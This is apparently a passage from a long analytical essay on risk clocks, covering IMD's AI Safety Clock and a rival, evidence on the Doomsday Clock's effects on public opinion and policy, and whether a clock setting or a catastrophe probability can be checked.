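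This interest could move the clock either way. A clock that approaches midnight attracts attention to the school, and worried managers may sign up for courses. But a school that teaches companies to adopt AI has little to gain from frightening them away from it. It suits IMD best to say that the risk is serious but manageable with the right knowledge, which is close to what Wade said at the launch: "the risk is serious, but it's not too late to act". Plenty of people with nothing to sell believe the same. The conflict of interest matters mainly because outsiders cannot check the last step of the method and must rely on the keeper's judgement.

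The IMD centre that launched the clock was then called the TONOMUS Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation. Wade was also the TONOMUS Professor of Strategy and Digital at IMD, according to an earlier version of the clock's page from the time of the 24-minute setting. TONOMUS is a technology company that belongs to NEOM, the Saudi state's project to build new cities on the Red Sea coast. A company whose name is on a centre and a professorship has usually given money, but IMD's texts about the clock mention neither a sum nor any terms. Wade had also held an earlier corporate title. The description of IMD's podcast *The launch of the AI safety clock* presents him as the holder of a chair named after Cisco, the American maker of network equipment.

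IMD's announcements in December 2024 and September 2025 included a note that the authors wrote with academic freedom and that TONOMUS did not necessarily share their views. By March 2026 the note was gone, and the titles of the centre and of Wade's chair no longer included TONOMUS's name. There is no sign that the company influenced a setting. All three moves in the TONOMUS years were toward midnight, which is not good publicity for a business that depends on AI.

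Published criticism of the clock is scarce. Improve the News, a site that summarises opposing opinions on the news, gives the critics' view in *'AI Safety Clock' Launches* but doesn't name any critics. They consider the clock sensationalist, say it has "little scientific merit" compared with the Doomsday Clock, and think it distracts from present problems such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and AI's use of resources.

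The comparison with the Doomsday Clock is only partly right. Neither keeper has a formula, so the Bulletin's method is no more scientific than IMD's. But the Bulletin names the board members who decide, and many of them have spent their careers studying the dangers they judge, while the two people who wrote IMD's announcements specialise in business strategy and technology. The charge that the AI Safety Clock distracts from present problems is weaker still, because in March 2026 IMD counted layoffs and the risk to women's jobs. If anything, IMD gives present problems more attention than its definition of midnight allows.

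### Eight minutes at INHUMAIN.AI

IMD's clock has at least one competitor. *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), on a website called INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight minutes to midnight in February 2026, when IMD's clock was at 20. IMD defines midnight as the point at which AI could become dangerous, while INHUMAIN.AI defines it as a catastrophe from which people could hardly recover, such as the permanent loss of control over critical infrastructure. Taken literally, the two clocks put that catastrophe closer than the point at which it becomes possible. They can differ this much because each keeper decided for itself what a minute means.

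INHUMAIN.AI does publish its scores, rating eight factors from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The concentration of computing power in a few companies gets 9, autonomous weapons and the lack of international cooperation get 8 each, and the companies' safety commitments get 5. The scores add up to 56 out of 80, or 70 percent, which the site equates with 11:52 p.m.

The addition is correct, but the site doesn't show how 70 percent becomes eight minutes to midnight. Seventy percent of an hour is 42 minutes, so a one-hour dial would show 11:42, which happens to be IMD's present setting. For 70 percent to fall at eight minutes to midnight, the dial would have to begin about 27 minutes before midnight, and the site gives no reason for such a dial.

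The site also labels each factor's weight as high, medium or low, but adds up the scores as if all the weights were equal. Counting high factors three times, medium twice and low once would raise the total only from 70 percent to about 72. The choice of factors probably matters more. Low public awareness and a lack of regulation both score 6, and a sceptic might ask why they should bring a catastrophe closer by the same amount.

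Like IMD, INHUMAIN.AI has interests of its own. It named itself in opposition to HUMAIN, an AI company backed by the Saudi state. It moved its clock a minute forward in January 2026 partly because HUMAIN had deployed its technology without an independent audit. It also lists such an audit among the seven developments that would move the clock back, alongside a binding international treaty on AI safety, though few other observers would rank the two together.

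Publishing the scores lets other people find mistakes. INHUMAIN.AI puts safety research at about 0.8 percent of AI investment, and a few lines later at 0.27 percent. Its figures, $820 million out of $300 billion, support the lower number. It invites corrections but doesn't name the members of the team that sets the clock. In February 2026 that team still gave the Doomsday Clock's setting as 90 seconds to midnight, although the Bulletin had since changed it twice.

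## Do risk clocks change what people think or do?

A risk clock can attract attention, teach people something, frighten them, or lead citizens and governments to act. The evidence that the Doomsday Clock has these effects gets weaker in that order. It plainly attracts attention every January, but no published experiment seems to have compared people who saw it with similar people who did not, so nobody can say how much it changes what people know, feel or do.

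For most of the Cold War, researchers studied how people perceive nuclear danger, but they then largely lost interest, which may explain the gap in research. In *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, an essay published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Vaidyanathan (2022) urged the Bulletin to study the clock's effect on the public more systematically. Vaidyanathan was then research assistant to Scott Sagan, a member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board.

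### A million views

People view the clock's annual statement more than a million times each year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2024 Annual Report*. The Bulletin's publications had almost seven million views in 2024, so the statement may account for about a seventh of them, if both figures count the same thing. The year's most-read article, on the death tolls at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had 385,000 views. The Bulletin has also said that the clock draws more daily visitors than any other feature of its website.

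Many more people hear about the clock from the news. The Scientific American blog post *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* (January 2016) described the Bulletin as "a magazine you almost certainly do not read", but said that every move of its clock makes headlines around the world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2018* lists coverage by outlets as different as Fox News and the Guardian. It also reproduces a New York Times crossword from June 2018 with the clue "It counts down to disaster". Crossword editors choose answers that most solvers will know, so the clue is good evidence that the clock is famous.

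It is less clear how long the attention lasts. The Scientific American blogger saw the clock trending on Twitter on announcement day and doubted many people would be tweeting about it the next day. Daily internet search figures would be a simple way to check.

The Bulletin seems to keep some of the people it attracts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* says that the announcement consistently brings new newsletter subscribers and social media followers. *Panic Time* (Kim, 2020), a Columbia Journalism Review article on the Bulletin, reported that monthly visits to the website had grown from 42,000 in 2013 to 236,000. By 2025 the site had more than 500,000 readers a month. But wars bring readers too, and readership surged in June 2025 when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. One article about the Fordow enrichment plant drew about 430,000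 views.

In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's chief executive, defends the clock on the grounds that a group of scientists probably could not get "the same global reach" by simply delivering a statement about existential risks. Statements do occasionally get worldwide coverage, as one did in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the signatories could hardly have made news by repeating it every year, whereas the clock has drawn coverage for decades, even in years when its hands did not move.

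IMD's AI Safety Clock has no comparable audience figures. Its early coverage included Wade's own article in Time and reports on trade and technology sites. IMD has no fixed announcement day that journalists can plan for.

### What people learn from a number

Rachel Bronson, Bell's predecessor, told Esquire Singapore that the clock captures the imagination because it is simple and blunt. She said that science can be off-putting and that the clock gives people something to talk about. Her claim that it starts conversations is reasonable, but the little evidence on whether it gives people a better idea of the danger is not favourable.

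Vaidyanathan gives the most detailed account of how people interpret the Doomsday Clock. She coached a Stanford team of six undergraduates for a national ethics competition, where they had to decide whether the board set the clock ethically. Each student spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives, and they reread the 2022 statement several times. They concluded that the board had considered the world situation carefully, but they could not tell how many seconds the Trump administration had moved the clock toward midnight or the Biden administration had moved it back. Their captain, Sarah Yribarren, thought the members had worked out "what the general vibe was" and put a number on it. When Vaidyanathan asked her for an accurate setting, she laughed and suggested four minutes to midnight. The clock then stood at 100 seconds.

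The six students are not a sample of the public, but they were bright, interested and had far more time than most people who see the headline. If they couldn't learn from the clock how dangerous the world was, a casual reader probably can't either. John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor, knew that people misread the number and told Scientific American that he understood the tendency to make it into "some kind of metric". The blogger replied that the way the Bulletin presents the clock pretty much guarantees this. Another critic objected in Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) that the clock undermines the Bulletin's stated mission of putting events into context.

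People also change their minds about nuclear danger when the clock has not moved. Fox and Fingerhut of the Associated Press reported a poll taken soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, in which 71 percent of Americans said the invasion had made the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world more likely. The board did not move the hands until January 2023, about ten months after the poll.

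Italian research from the same period suggests that such judgements can fade quickly. *Apocalypse now or later* (Lauriola, 2024) surveyed the same 397 people three times between March and May. Their reasoned estimates of the risk of nuclear war fell steadily as war news declined, while their feelings about the risk followed the emotional tone of the coverage. Women and older people started out more worried, and their views changed less. The study can't prove that the news caused the change, because the war was also changing. But if people's sense of danger weakens within weeks when there is less news, a single day of headlines in January is unlikely to affect it for the rest of the year.

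Experiments with more specific messages have had clearer results. In *Nuclear weapons risk communication*, Karl and Lytle (2020) showed a diverse national sample of Americans different messages about how to prepare for a nuclear attack. People who saw any of the messages remembered the recommended action better than those who saw none, and infographics worked best.

A second experiment concerned nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The University of Cambridge's *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023) reports that a brief look at recent findings made British and American participants more doubtful about nuclear retaliation. According to IFLScience's *We are not frightened enough*, support for retaliation was 16 percent lower in the United States and 13 percent lower in Britain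 among people who had seen infographics of the findings. The difference was larger among supporters of the governing parties, at 36 percent for Democrats and 33 percent for Conservatives.

These results show that a short, frightening message about nuclear war can teach people something and even change their opinion of a policy. They don't carry over to the clock very well, because each message contained a fact that people could use, and a setting of 85 seconds to midnight doesn't. The messages told participants what to do in an attack, or what a nuclear war would do to the climate and the food supply.

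An experiment to measure the clock's own effect is missing, but it would be cheap to run. Researchers could give one group a news story that includes the clock and the board's reasons, a second group the same story without the clock, and a third group an unrelated story. They could then ask all three groups how likely they think a nuclear war is, what they remember from the story, and whether they would write to a politician. A month later, they could repeat the questions. The effect of the clock would be the difference between the first two groups' answers. If the clock mainly helps people remember the board's reasons, that difference should be larger after a month than on the first day.

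### Fear with something to do

World Politics Review's *Apocalypse Now* describes the clock's purpose as instilling fear in the hope of changing political behaviour. Psychologists call such messages fear appeals and have run experiments on them since the 1950s, mostly about health. In 2015, the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined results from 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, which means about 61 percent of people who saw a fear appeal would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the appeal made no difference.

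The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the threat (0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 without such a statement). Psychologists call this belief efficacy, and it includes confidence both that an action works and that one can carry it out. The usual explanation is that frightened people who see a way to reduce the danger will often take it, while those who don't may reduce their fear instead, by denying the threat or thinking about something else.

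Psychologists disagree about how well fear appeals work when people don't feel able to respond to the threat. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues drew on a smaller set of stricter experiments, which measured behaviour, to argue that a threat works only when people feel able to respond. Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals had a small benefit even when they didn't tell people they could respond effectively, and found no conditions in which the appeals backfired. Either way, a frightening clock with no advice would probably do little. There is less support for the stronger claim that it makes people behave worse.

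The health studies are an imperfect guide to the clock because smokers who read a frightening leaflet can quit on their own, while arms treaties depend on governments. Vaidyanathan thinks citizens have more room to act on climate change, since they can change what they buy as well as how they vote, while their power over nuclear weapons is "much more speculative". Fear appeals also work better when they recommend something people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, but political pressure has to continue for years.

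The Bulletin does give citizens advice. Levy reported that board members at the January 2026 announcement told people to agree on the facts and then take their community's concerns to local leaders. Bell said people must demand that their leaders deal with the risks or find leaders who will. This advice is sensible, but local leaders don't control nuclear weapons, and headlines rarely have room for it. Bell's other remark may do more for people's sense of efficacy: "The clock has turned back before. And it can again." This is true, and it implies that past efforts worked. But the clock has moved back only once since the end of 1991, by one minute in 2010, and most people under thirty are unlikely to remember that.

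A clock also implies a deadline, and the evidence on how people respond to deadlines comes more from games about climate change than from studies of countdowns. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave groups of ten people money that they could keep or pay into a common fund. If the fund stayed below a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss. When the players knew the threshold, most groups paid in enough to avoid the loss. When they knew only that it lay within a wide range, they almost always fell short.

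Those players weren't shown a clock, and ten people in a laboratory are much easier to organise than two hundred governments. Still, the result suggests that a limit helps people cooperate when they know where it is. A computed countdown such as the Climate Clock at least gives a date, although nothing sudden necessarily happens at 1.5 degrees of warming. The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock have the alarm of a deadline but don't give a date or a known limit.

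### Mixed threats and permanent alert

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has both defended the clock and raised one of the main objections to it. In *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, Sandberg (2015) wrote that the clock measures the "strong feeling of urgency" of the people who run it. He argued that predictions of doom are rarely informative, but that good ones can be "directive" because they urge people to fix the world. He compared expert judgement of such dangers to the children's game in which players hear only "warmer" or "colder", and the hints are useful if they help someone move in the right direction.

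A year later he objected that the clock's "grab bag of threats" can induce paralysis. People are more likely to succeed at smaller tasks, such as making it harder for a nuclear weapon to go off by accident, than at saving the world from everything at once. The two opinions are compatible. "Colder" is a useful hint when a player is looking for one object, but the clock gives a single hint for nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI, so people can't tell from it which threat to work on.

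The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, applies the argument to governments. It thinks that treating every risk as infinite makes it harder to set priorities or to accept a small risk to reduce a large one, and produces "conflicting anxieties". Nuclear power, for example, can replace fossil fuels but also spreads knowledge and materials that a country could use for weapons. Kim reported that Robert Socolow, a physicist who was on the board, told the Bulletin's 2019 meeting that he was "still going back and forth" on it. But his indecision comes from a real conflict between two dangers, which would exist without the clock. The board also publishes separate recommendations for each threat, so anyone who reads past the number can find smaller tasks to work on.

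In *Nuclear threats?*, Wellerstein (2023) makes a narrower criticism. He calls the clock a potent way to communicate nuclear scares, since the danger can rise within a week and fall within a year. Climate change brings neither a sudden threat nor the hope of a quick resolution, so he suggests it may need its own symbol. This criticism is more convincing than the general charge of paralysis, because it can be used to predict which risks the clock should work for. AI would be hard to classify this way, because a new model can change the risk in a day, as a nuclear crisis can, but developers rarely withdraw a capability once it has spread.

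Another complaint is that the alarm is constant. Alex Barasch argued in Slate that putting humanity on "permanent, blanket high-alert" helps neither policy nor science. James Ball made the same point in the New Statesman (2023), noting that the clock has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight: "If you’re always on red alert, you’re never actually on red alert." He also thought that 90 seconds to midnight was more likely to make people give up than to energise them, and that the yearly announcement terrified some people "with no good productive end".

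Vaidyanathan reports that Adam Mount, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, has had to write to members of the public who were having suicidal thoughts because they believed a nuclear war was about to begin. Mount did not attribute their fear to the clock, and the war in Ukraine was reason enough to be afraid. But his experience is a good reason to find out how the clock's announcement affects people who are already anxious.

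By 2026 critics were complaining that the clock bored people, whereas earlier ones had complained that it terrified them. A reporter who had watched the ceremony for ten years wrote in 404 Media of feeling "numb and cynical about it" and saw no need for the reminder. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran arms control expert, believed that the world was seconds from nuclear catastrophe, but he feared that the clock loses its power so close to midnight and wondered what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean. A high school poetry team from Chicago had expressed something similar in 2018, in lines that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed in its annual report. The students wrote that doomsday had become "the noise that wakes us" every morning. They had remembered the clock and used it to write about school shootings and the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, but they treated it as a daily alarm,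 which people can learn to ignore.

Bell replies that the audience is growing, and the Bulletin's figures support her. Cirincione adds that nobody who has tried to invent a better symbol has come close, so the Bulletin would be foolish to give this one up. Neither reply quite answers the reporter. Journalists can cover the clock while bored by it, and people can view it without feeling anything. The critics, however, have only described their own reactions or guessed at other people's.

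Many Americans worry about nuclear war, whether or not the clock has affected them. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will get into a nuclear war*, 46 percent of Americans expected their country to be in a nuclear war within ten years, and most were worried about experiencing one. These people already know the danger exists, but they may not believe they can reduce it. Research on fear appeals suggests that giving them a reason to believe they can would do more to make them act than moving the clock another four seconds closer to midnight.

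### From the press conference to a treaty

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is cautious in claiming to have influenced policy. Its January 2019 statement, reprinted in its annual report for 2018, said that the clock had moved away from midnight in the past because "wise leaders acted" under pressure from informed citizens. By this account, the clock deserves credit only if it helped to inform those citizens.

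Comparing dates alone can't show that the Doomsday Clock influences political decisions. Its hands have usually moved back after governments signed a treaty, so the treaty explains the move. To show that the clock had influence, we would need a leader or campaign that changed course after the clock was set, and some reason to think they would not have done so anyway.

The early 1980s are the best period in which to look for an effect. The board moved the clock to four minutes to midnight in January 1981. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. But the marchers had more direct reasons to be afraid, including new missiles in Europe and officials who talked about winning a nuclear war. Reagan recorded a different influence in his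 diary, writing that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". The film showed people what a nuclear war would do to an ordinary town, much as the infographics on nuclear winter did forty years later.

More recently, the clock has helped the Bulletin's leaders get meetings with politicians. Kim reports that Bronson, Jerry Brown and the former defence secretary William Perry met Nancy Pelosi and Charles Schumer, the leading Democrats in Congress, just after the 2019 announcement. They argued for arms control and science-based climate policies, but did not lobby for a particular bill. Brown was not satisfied with what such visits achieved. He wrote in the annual report that some leaders in Congress were very concerned about nuclear dangers, but "not nearly enough of them".

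The board's recommendations from January 2019 allow a rough check. It asked the United States and Russia to save the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and to extend New START, and it asked the Trump administration to reconsider leaving the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran. The missile treaty ended that August, and the United States never returned to the Iran deal. The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, and the United States rejoined the Paris agreement the same month. Both steps came after Joe Biden, who had campaigned on them, replaced Trump as president. The clock may have added to the many arguments his supporters already had.

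Foreign governments notice the clock too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2023 Doomsday Clock mentions* includes a Reuters story headlined "Kremlin expresses alarm over ‘Doomsday Clock’". Russia continued its war in Ukraine, the main reason for that year's move, and suspended its participation in New START a month after the announcement. A government can agree that the world is in danger and blame someone else for it without disputing the clock's single number.

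The political scientist Juha Vuori treats the Doomsday Clock as an attempt at securitization, which means persuading an audience that something threatens its survival and justifies exceptional measures. *A Timely Prophet* (Vuori 2010) follows the clock's moves in both directions and distinguishes the scientists' arguments, which appeal to reason, from the symbol, which appeals to feeling. Vuori concludes that images can help or hinder securitization, but he finds it hard to see how they could establish a new threat without something to anchor them. He studied what the scientists did, so his analysis doesn't show how many people they persuaded. It suggests that the Doomsday Clock had an advantage in 1947 because everyone had heard of Hiroshima. The catastrophe IMD's clock warns of has no such precedent, and the borrowed symbol may not be enough to make people take it seriously.

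People who are already campaigning probably make the most practical use of the clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists briefs advocacy groups before each announcement and gives them material to share. It reports that groups including the Arms Control Association, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, used the 2026 setting in posts, emails and opinion articles. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Doomsday Clock remains perilously close to midnight* (2024), for example, combines news of the setting with a call for citizens to demand that their elected officials act. That call supplies the efficacy that the number lacks, at least for people who read the group's website.

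Such pressure could matter, because officials respond to public opinion. In survey experiments, British members of parliament and American and British officials were more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country when the public strongly supported it. Public opposition might similarly restrain them. But the clock would first have to change public opinion, and there is no evidence that it does.

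Success would also be hard to recognise. Sandberg points out that warnings about dangers from human behaviour can be self-defeating, and gives the clock as an example. If a warning persuaded governments to prevent a catastrophe, sceptics could call the warning a false alarm. Failure is easier to see. Before the 2026 announcement, the Chicago Tribune used the clock to argue for renewing New START, but the treaty expired on schedule the week after the announcement.

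## Can a clock's setting be wrong?

A clock's setting can be wrong only if it represents a claim about the world, and critics of the Doomsday Clock doubt that it does. Its hands have "no literal meaning", according to *Threshold, budget and deadline*, a study of how people talk about climate limits. In *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, Ball (2023) compared the announcements to shouting every year for more than 70 years that the end is nigh, and asked, "Do we just wait for them to be correct?"

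Later events would not show whether a clock's setting had been right. A nuclear war next year would not prove that 85 seconds to midnight was the right setting for the Doomsday Clock, since a war could also begin with the clock at ten minutes. If the next fifty years passed without a nuclear war, the Science and Security Board could say that the danger had been real and the world had been lucky.

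Other critics say the Doomsday Clock gives false alarms. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026) compares it to a smoke alarm too close to the oven, which goes off so often that people pull out the batteries. A critic can't consistently make both this complaint and the complaint that no event can contradict the clock, because a false alarm is a claim that turned out to be untrue.

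### More dangerous than last year

Diagnoses can be wrong, so a clock's setting can be wrong even if it is, as the Bulletin argues, a diagnosis and not a forecast. The comparison behind each setting can also be wrong, because the world either is or isn't more dangerous than it was a year ago, even though nobody can observe the danger directly.

Facts that come to light later could be evidence against the comparison. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that it was unclear whether the air strikes of June 2025 had constrained Iran's nuclear efforts or persuaded the country to pursue weapons covertly, but the board still listed the strikes among the year's bad news. If Iranian documents show that the programme ended with the strikes, the board was wrong to count them as bad news. Historians made a discovery of this kind when they learned how close a Soviet submarine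 had come to firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

Close calls are more direct evidence. Suppose governments released files showing four serious false alarms in 2024 but only one in 2025. That would be a reason to doubt the board's decision to move the clock forward in January 2026, though a weak one, because such small numbers vary a lot by chance. If false alarms occurred independently and their underlying rate doubled from two a year to four, there would still be about a 27 percent chance of seeing no more in the second year than in the first.

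The comparison as a whole is harder to refute than any one of the reasons for it. The board could concede the point about Iran and still cite the war in Ukraine, the end of New START or the temperature record. Because the board has never published weights for its reasons, nobody can say how many would have to be wrong before the world counted as safer.

An article in Gizmodo, written after the January 2022 decision, questions whether the clock's hands have always moved in the right direction. It argues that a softer line by one superpower in the 1960s would probably have moved the hands away from midnight, but might have emboldened one side to think it could win a nuclear war. Nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently, but this applies to every opinion about deterrence, including the opinion that the Bulletin exaggerates. Historians often make such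 comparisons, and some are better supported than others.

The comparison with last year is therefore a claim that evidence can count against, though slowly and in part. The dial also conveys that the danger is very great, whichever way the hands last moved. Ball likens this to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. No one can check this second claim, because the Bulletin has never said what level of danger would justify a setting far from midnight.

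### Seventy-nine years without catastrophe

When the board moved the clock to three minutes to midnight in January 2015, a journalist pointed out that the Bulletin had been moving the hands for 68 years and the world had not ended, and asked why anyone should believe it this time. According to Anders Sandberg's essay for The Conversation (2015), the panel members replied that they were "not in the business of forecasting". Sandberg then addresses the question himself, using dice.

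Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the yearly risk is not high. The table gives the chance of getting from 1947 to 2026 without a catastrophe if the risk had been the same every year. For example, if the yearly risk is 1 percent, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 79 years is 0.99 to the power of 79, or 0.45.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 79 years without catastrophe |
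|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The world's survival since 1947 all but rules out a constant yearly risk of 10 percent and makes 5 percent hard to believe. But someone who thought in 1947 that yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent were equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. For those odds to reach twenty to one, the world would have to survive until 2278, 331 years after 1947.

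The difference between those two risks is large for anyone alive today. Over the next 80 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to a 55 percent chance.

If the board had announced a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every January since 1947, and had been right every time, there would still have been nearly an even chance that the catastrophe never happened. For the same reason, the end of the Cold War without a nuclear exchange is weak evidence that it was safe. Michael Lemonick, the Scientific American blogger, mentioned that outcome when he doubted that the danger in 2016 was measurably greater than at the height of the Cold War. He may have been right, but the lack of a nuclear war does little to support his view.

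In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' FAQ, Kennette Benedict wrote that the catastrophe the Doomsday Clock warns of had not occurred because national leaders "have so far heeded warnings", opened channels to their adversaries and negotiated treaties. That is probably part of the truth, but using it to defend the clock makes it even harder to show that a setting is wrong. Nothing can count against the warnings if survival shows that they worked and a catastrophe would show that they were justified.

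The survival argument is even weaker for AI, because systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe have not existed for long. IMD's clock has been running for a little over two years. Even if the yearly risk were 10 percent, the chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe would be 81 percent.

### Probabilities have the same trouble

One remedy is to replace the clock with a probability. Sandberg used only the years of survival to calculate a 1.4 percent chance of nuclear war per year. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.036 percent to 5.1 percent, so the upper bound was about 140 times the lower.

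His numbers match a textbook method that starts by assuming every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely in 1945, then adjusts for 70 years without a nuclear war. The best estimate is 1/(70 + 2), or about 1.4 percent a year. A different standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, would have halved that to 0.7 percent.

For 2026, Sandberg's method gives a risk of 1/83, or 1.2 percent. The estimate fell between 2015 and 2026, while the Doomsday Clock moved from three minutes to midnight to 85 seconds. The estimate falls after every year without a war, whatever governments do, so a new arms race doesn't affect it. The board can consider an arms race when it sets the clock, but it has no rule for how years without a war should change the setting.

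Sandberg did not trust his own figure. He wrote in The Conversation that such estimates are "actively misleading" when the dangers come from people, because the calculation needs a list of assumptions and at least one of them is probably wrong. With two colleagues, he had already worked out how much a mistake of this kind can matter. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, an expert who calculates the risk of a disaster is really giving the risk on the condition that the argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

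P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed and, if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the physicist's figure. Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. The problem is greatest for very small probabilities. A one in a thousand chance of error hardly affects an estimate of 1 percent, although the chance of error in an estimate of nuclear war is surely much higher than one in a thousand.

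A probability can also be as arbitrary as a clock setting. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that destroyed the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly treated a risk of about three in a million as the limit of what was acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* looked for the origin of this figure in the scientists' technical analysis, which gave convincing reasons why the disaster could not happen but no result from which anyone could have derived the figure.

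Researchers have since developed many more methods. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found strengths and weaknesses in each method. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to an earlier version of that review, adds that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their frequency from past events.

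Researchers estimating the risk of nuclear war at least have false alarms and crises to count. Some base their estimates directly on these, while others break a war down into the errors and misunderstandings that would have to combine to start it. According to *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, their results differ partly because some measure the average risk per year and others the risk during a crisis. But even a single method can give answers that differ by orders of magnitude under different assumptions.

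AI has no comparable record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that no standard method exists for calculating "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and that every figure is one person's subjective assessment. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. *Extinction of the human species* notes that he meant such figures to show the right order of magnitude.

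An order of magnitude may be enough for some purposes. Sandberg suggested comparing what is known about the nuclear risk with an acceptable risk of Armageddon, and calling the nuclear risk "unacceptably high". This sounds vaguer than 1.4 percent, but it is easier to defend. The bottom of his interval, 0.036 percent a year, is 120 times Compton's limit of three in a million. Compton was thinking of the end of the world, which is worse than most nuclear wars, so a reader might reasonably accept ten times as much risk of a war. The bottom of the interval would still be twelve times that higher limit. The board could likewise make the clock's second message checkable by stating how much danger it would accept.

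### Hours and centuries

Lemonick's main objection was that the clock combines threats with "completely different timescales". He wrote in Scientific American that a devastating nuclear war could happen within hours, but climate change, even in the worst case, would take a century or more to melt the Greenland ice sheet and raise the sea by 20 feet. One minute on the clock could therefore stand for anything from a day to a hundred years.

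Yearly probabilities would put some of these threats on a common scale, but a single total would still hide a lot. For example, if the nuclear danger fell while the danger from AI rose, the total might not show either change.

| | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Second year | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

A clock that tracked the total would not move. (Strictly, the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes falls from 1.198 to 1.197 percent if they are independent.) But the best response may have changed. Suppose that halving the nuclear risk costs two billion dollars a year and halving the AI risk costs one billion. In the first year, each billion spent on nuclear safety removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, and each billion spent on AI safety removes 0.1. In the second year, the figures are 0.175 and 0.25. A government with one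 billion to spend should therefore switch from nuclear safety to AI safety, but the unchanged clock would not show this.

Climate change is harder to fit into the table because this year's emissions will do most of their harm later. It would add little to the total if the board counted only the harm that occurs within a year, but much more if the board counted all the harm that a year's emissions make unavoidable. Either method would be reasonable, but the board's 2026 statement includes both kinds of evidence, from deaths in European heatwaves to disappointing climate summits.

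The Bulletin has declined to say which threat is greater. In the FAQ, Benedict compared the question to arguing in a burning house about whether it is better to die from smoke or a falling timber. Her stronger point was that the threats are connected. If emissions continue, fresh water could become scarcer, and the resulting conflicts might turn into nuclear wars. Cutting emissions would then reduce the nuclear danger as well, so a table with a separate column for each threat would be misleading too. Still, if people have time to address only one threat, they should debate which is greater.

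Gizmodo goes too far the other way in calling it absurd to weigh a possible biological attack by terrorists against the extension of a nuclear treaty, since governments weigh such things whenever they write a budget. Life expectancy also combines dangers as different as car crashes and smoking, and a fall in it is worth knowing about. Statisticians can combine these dangers because they know how many people die at each age. They also publish the causes of death separately, while the Bulletin publishes no such breakdown for its clock.

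IMD reduces this problem by covering only AI. But it has counted both autonomous weapons and office layoffs as reasons to move its clock, and these are not much easier to add together than war and climate change.

### Would another panel agree?

Critics call the Doomsday Clock opaque partly because its setters keep their method secret. Vaughan (2020), in *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency*, complained that the public must take the setters' word that there is a careful method behind each move. When Lemonick asked John Mecklin how the board decides, Mecklin told him, "We don’t reveal the exact specifics, just because that’s the policy." He would say only that the result was the best judgement of top experts who know the situation in detail. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, said that a huge amount of discussion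 ends in agreement on a number, which he called "frankly arbitrary".

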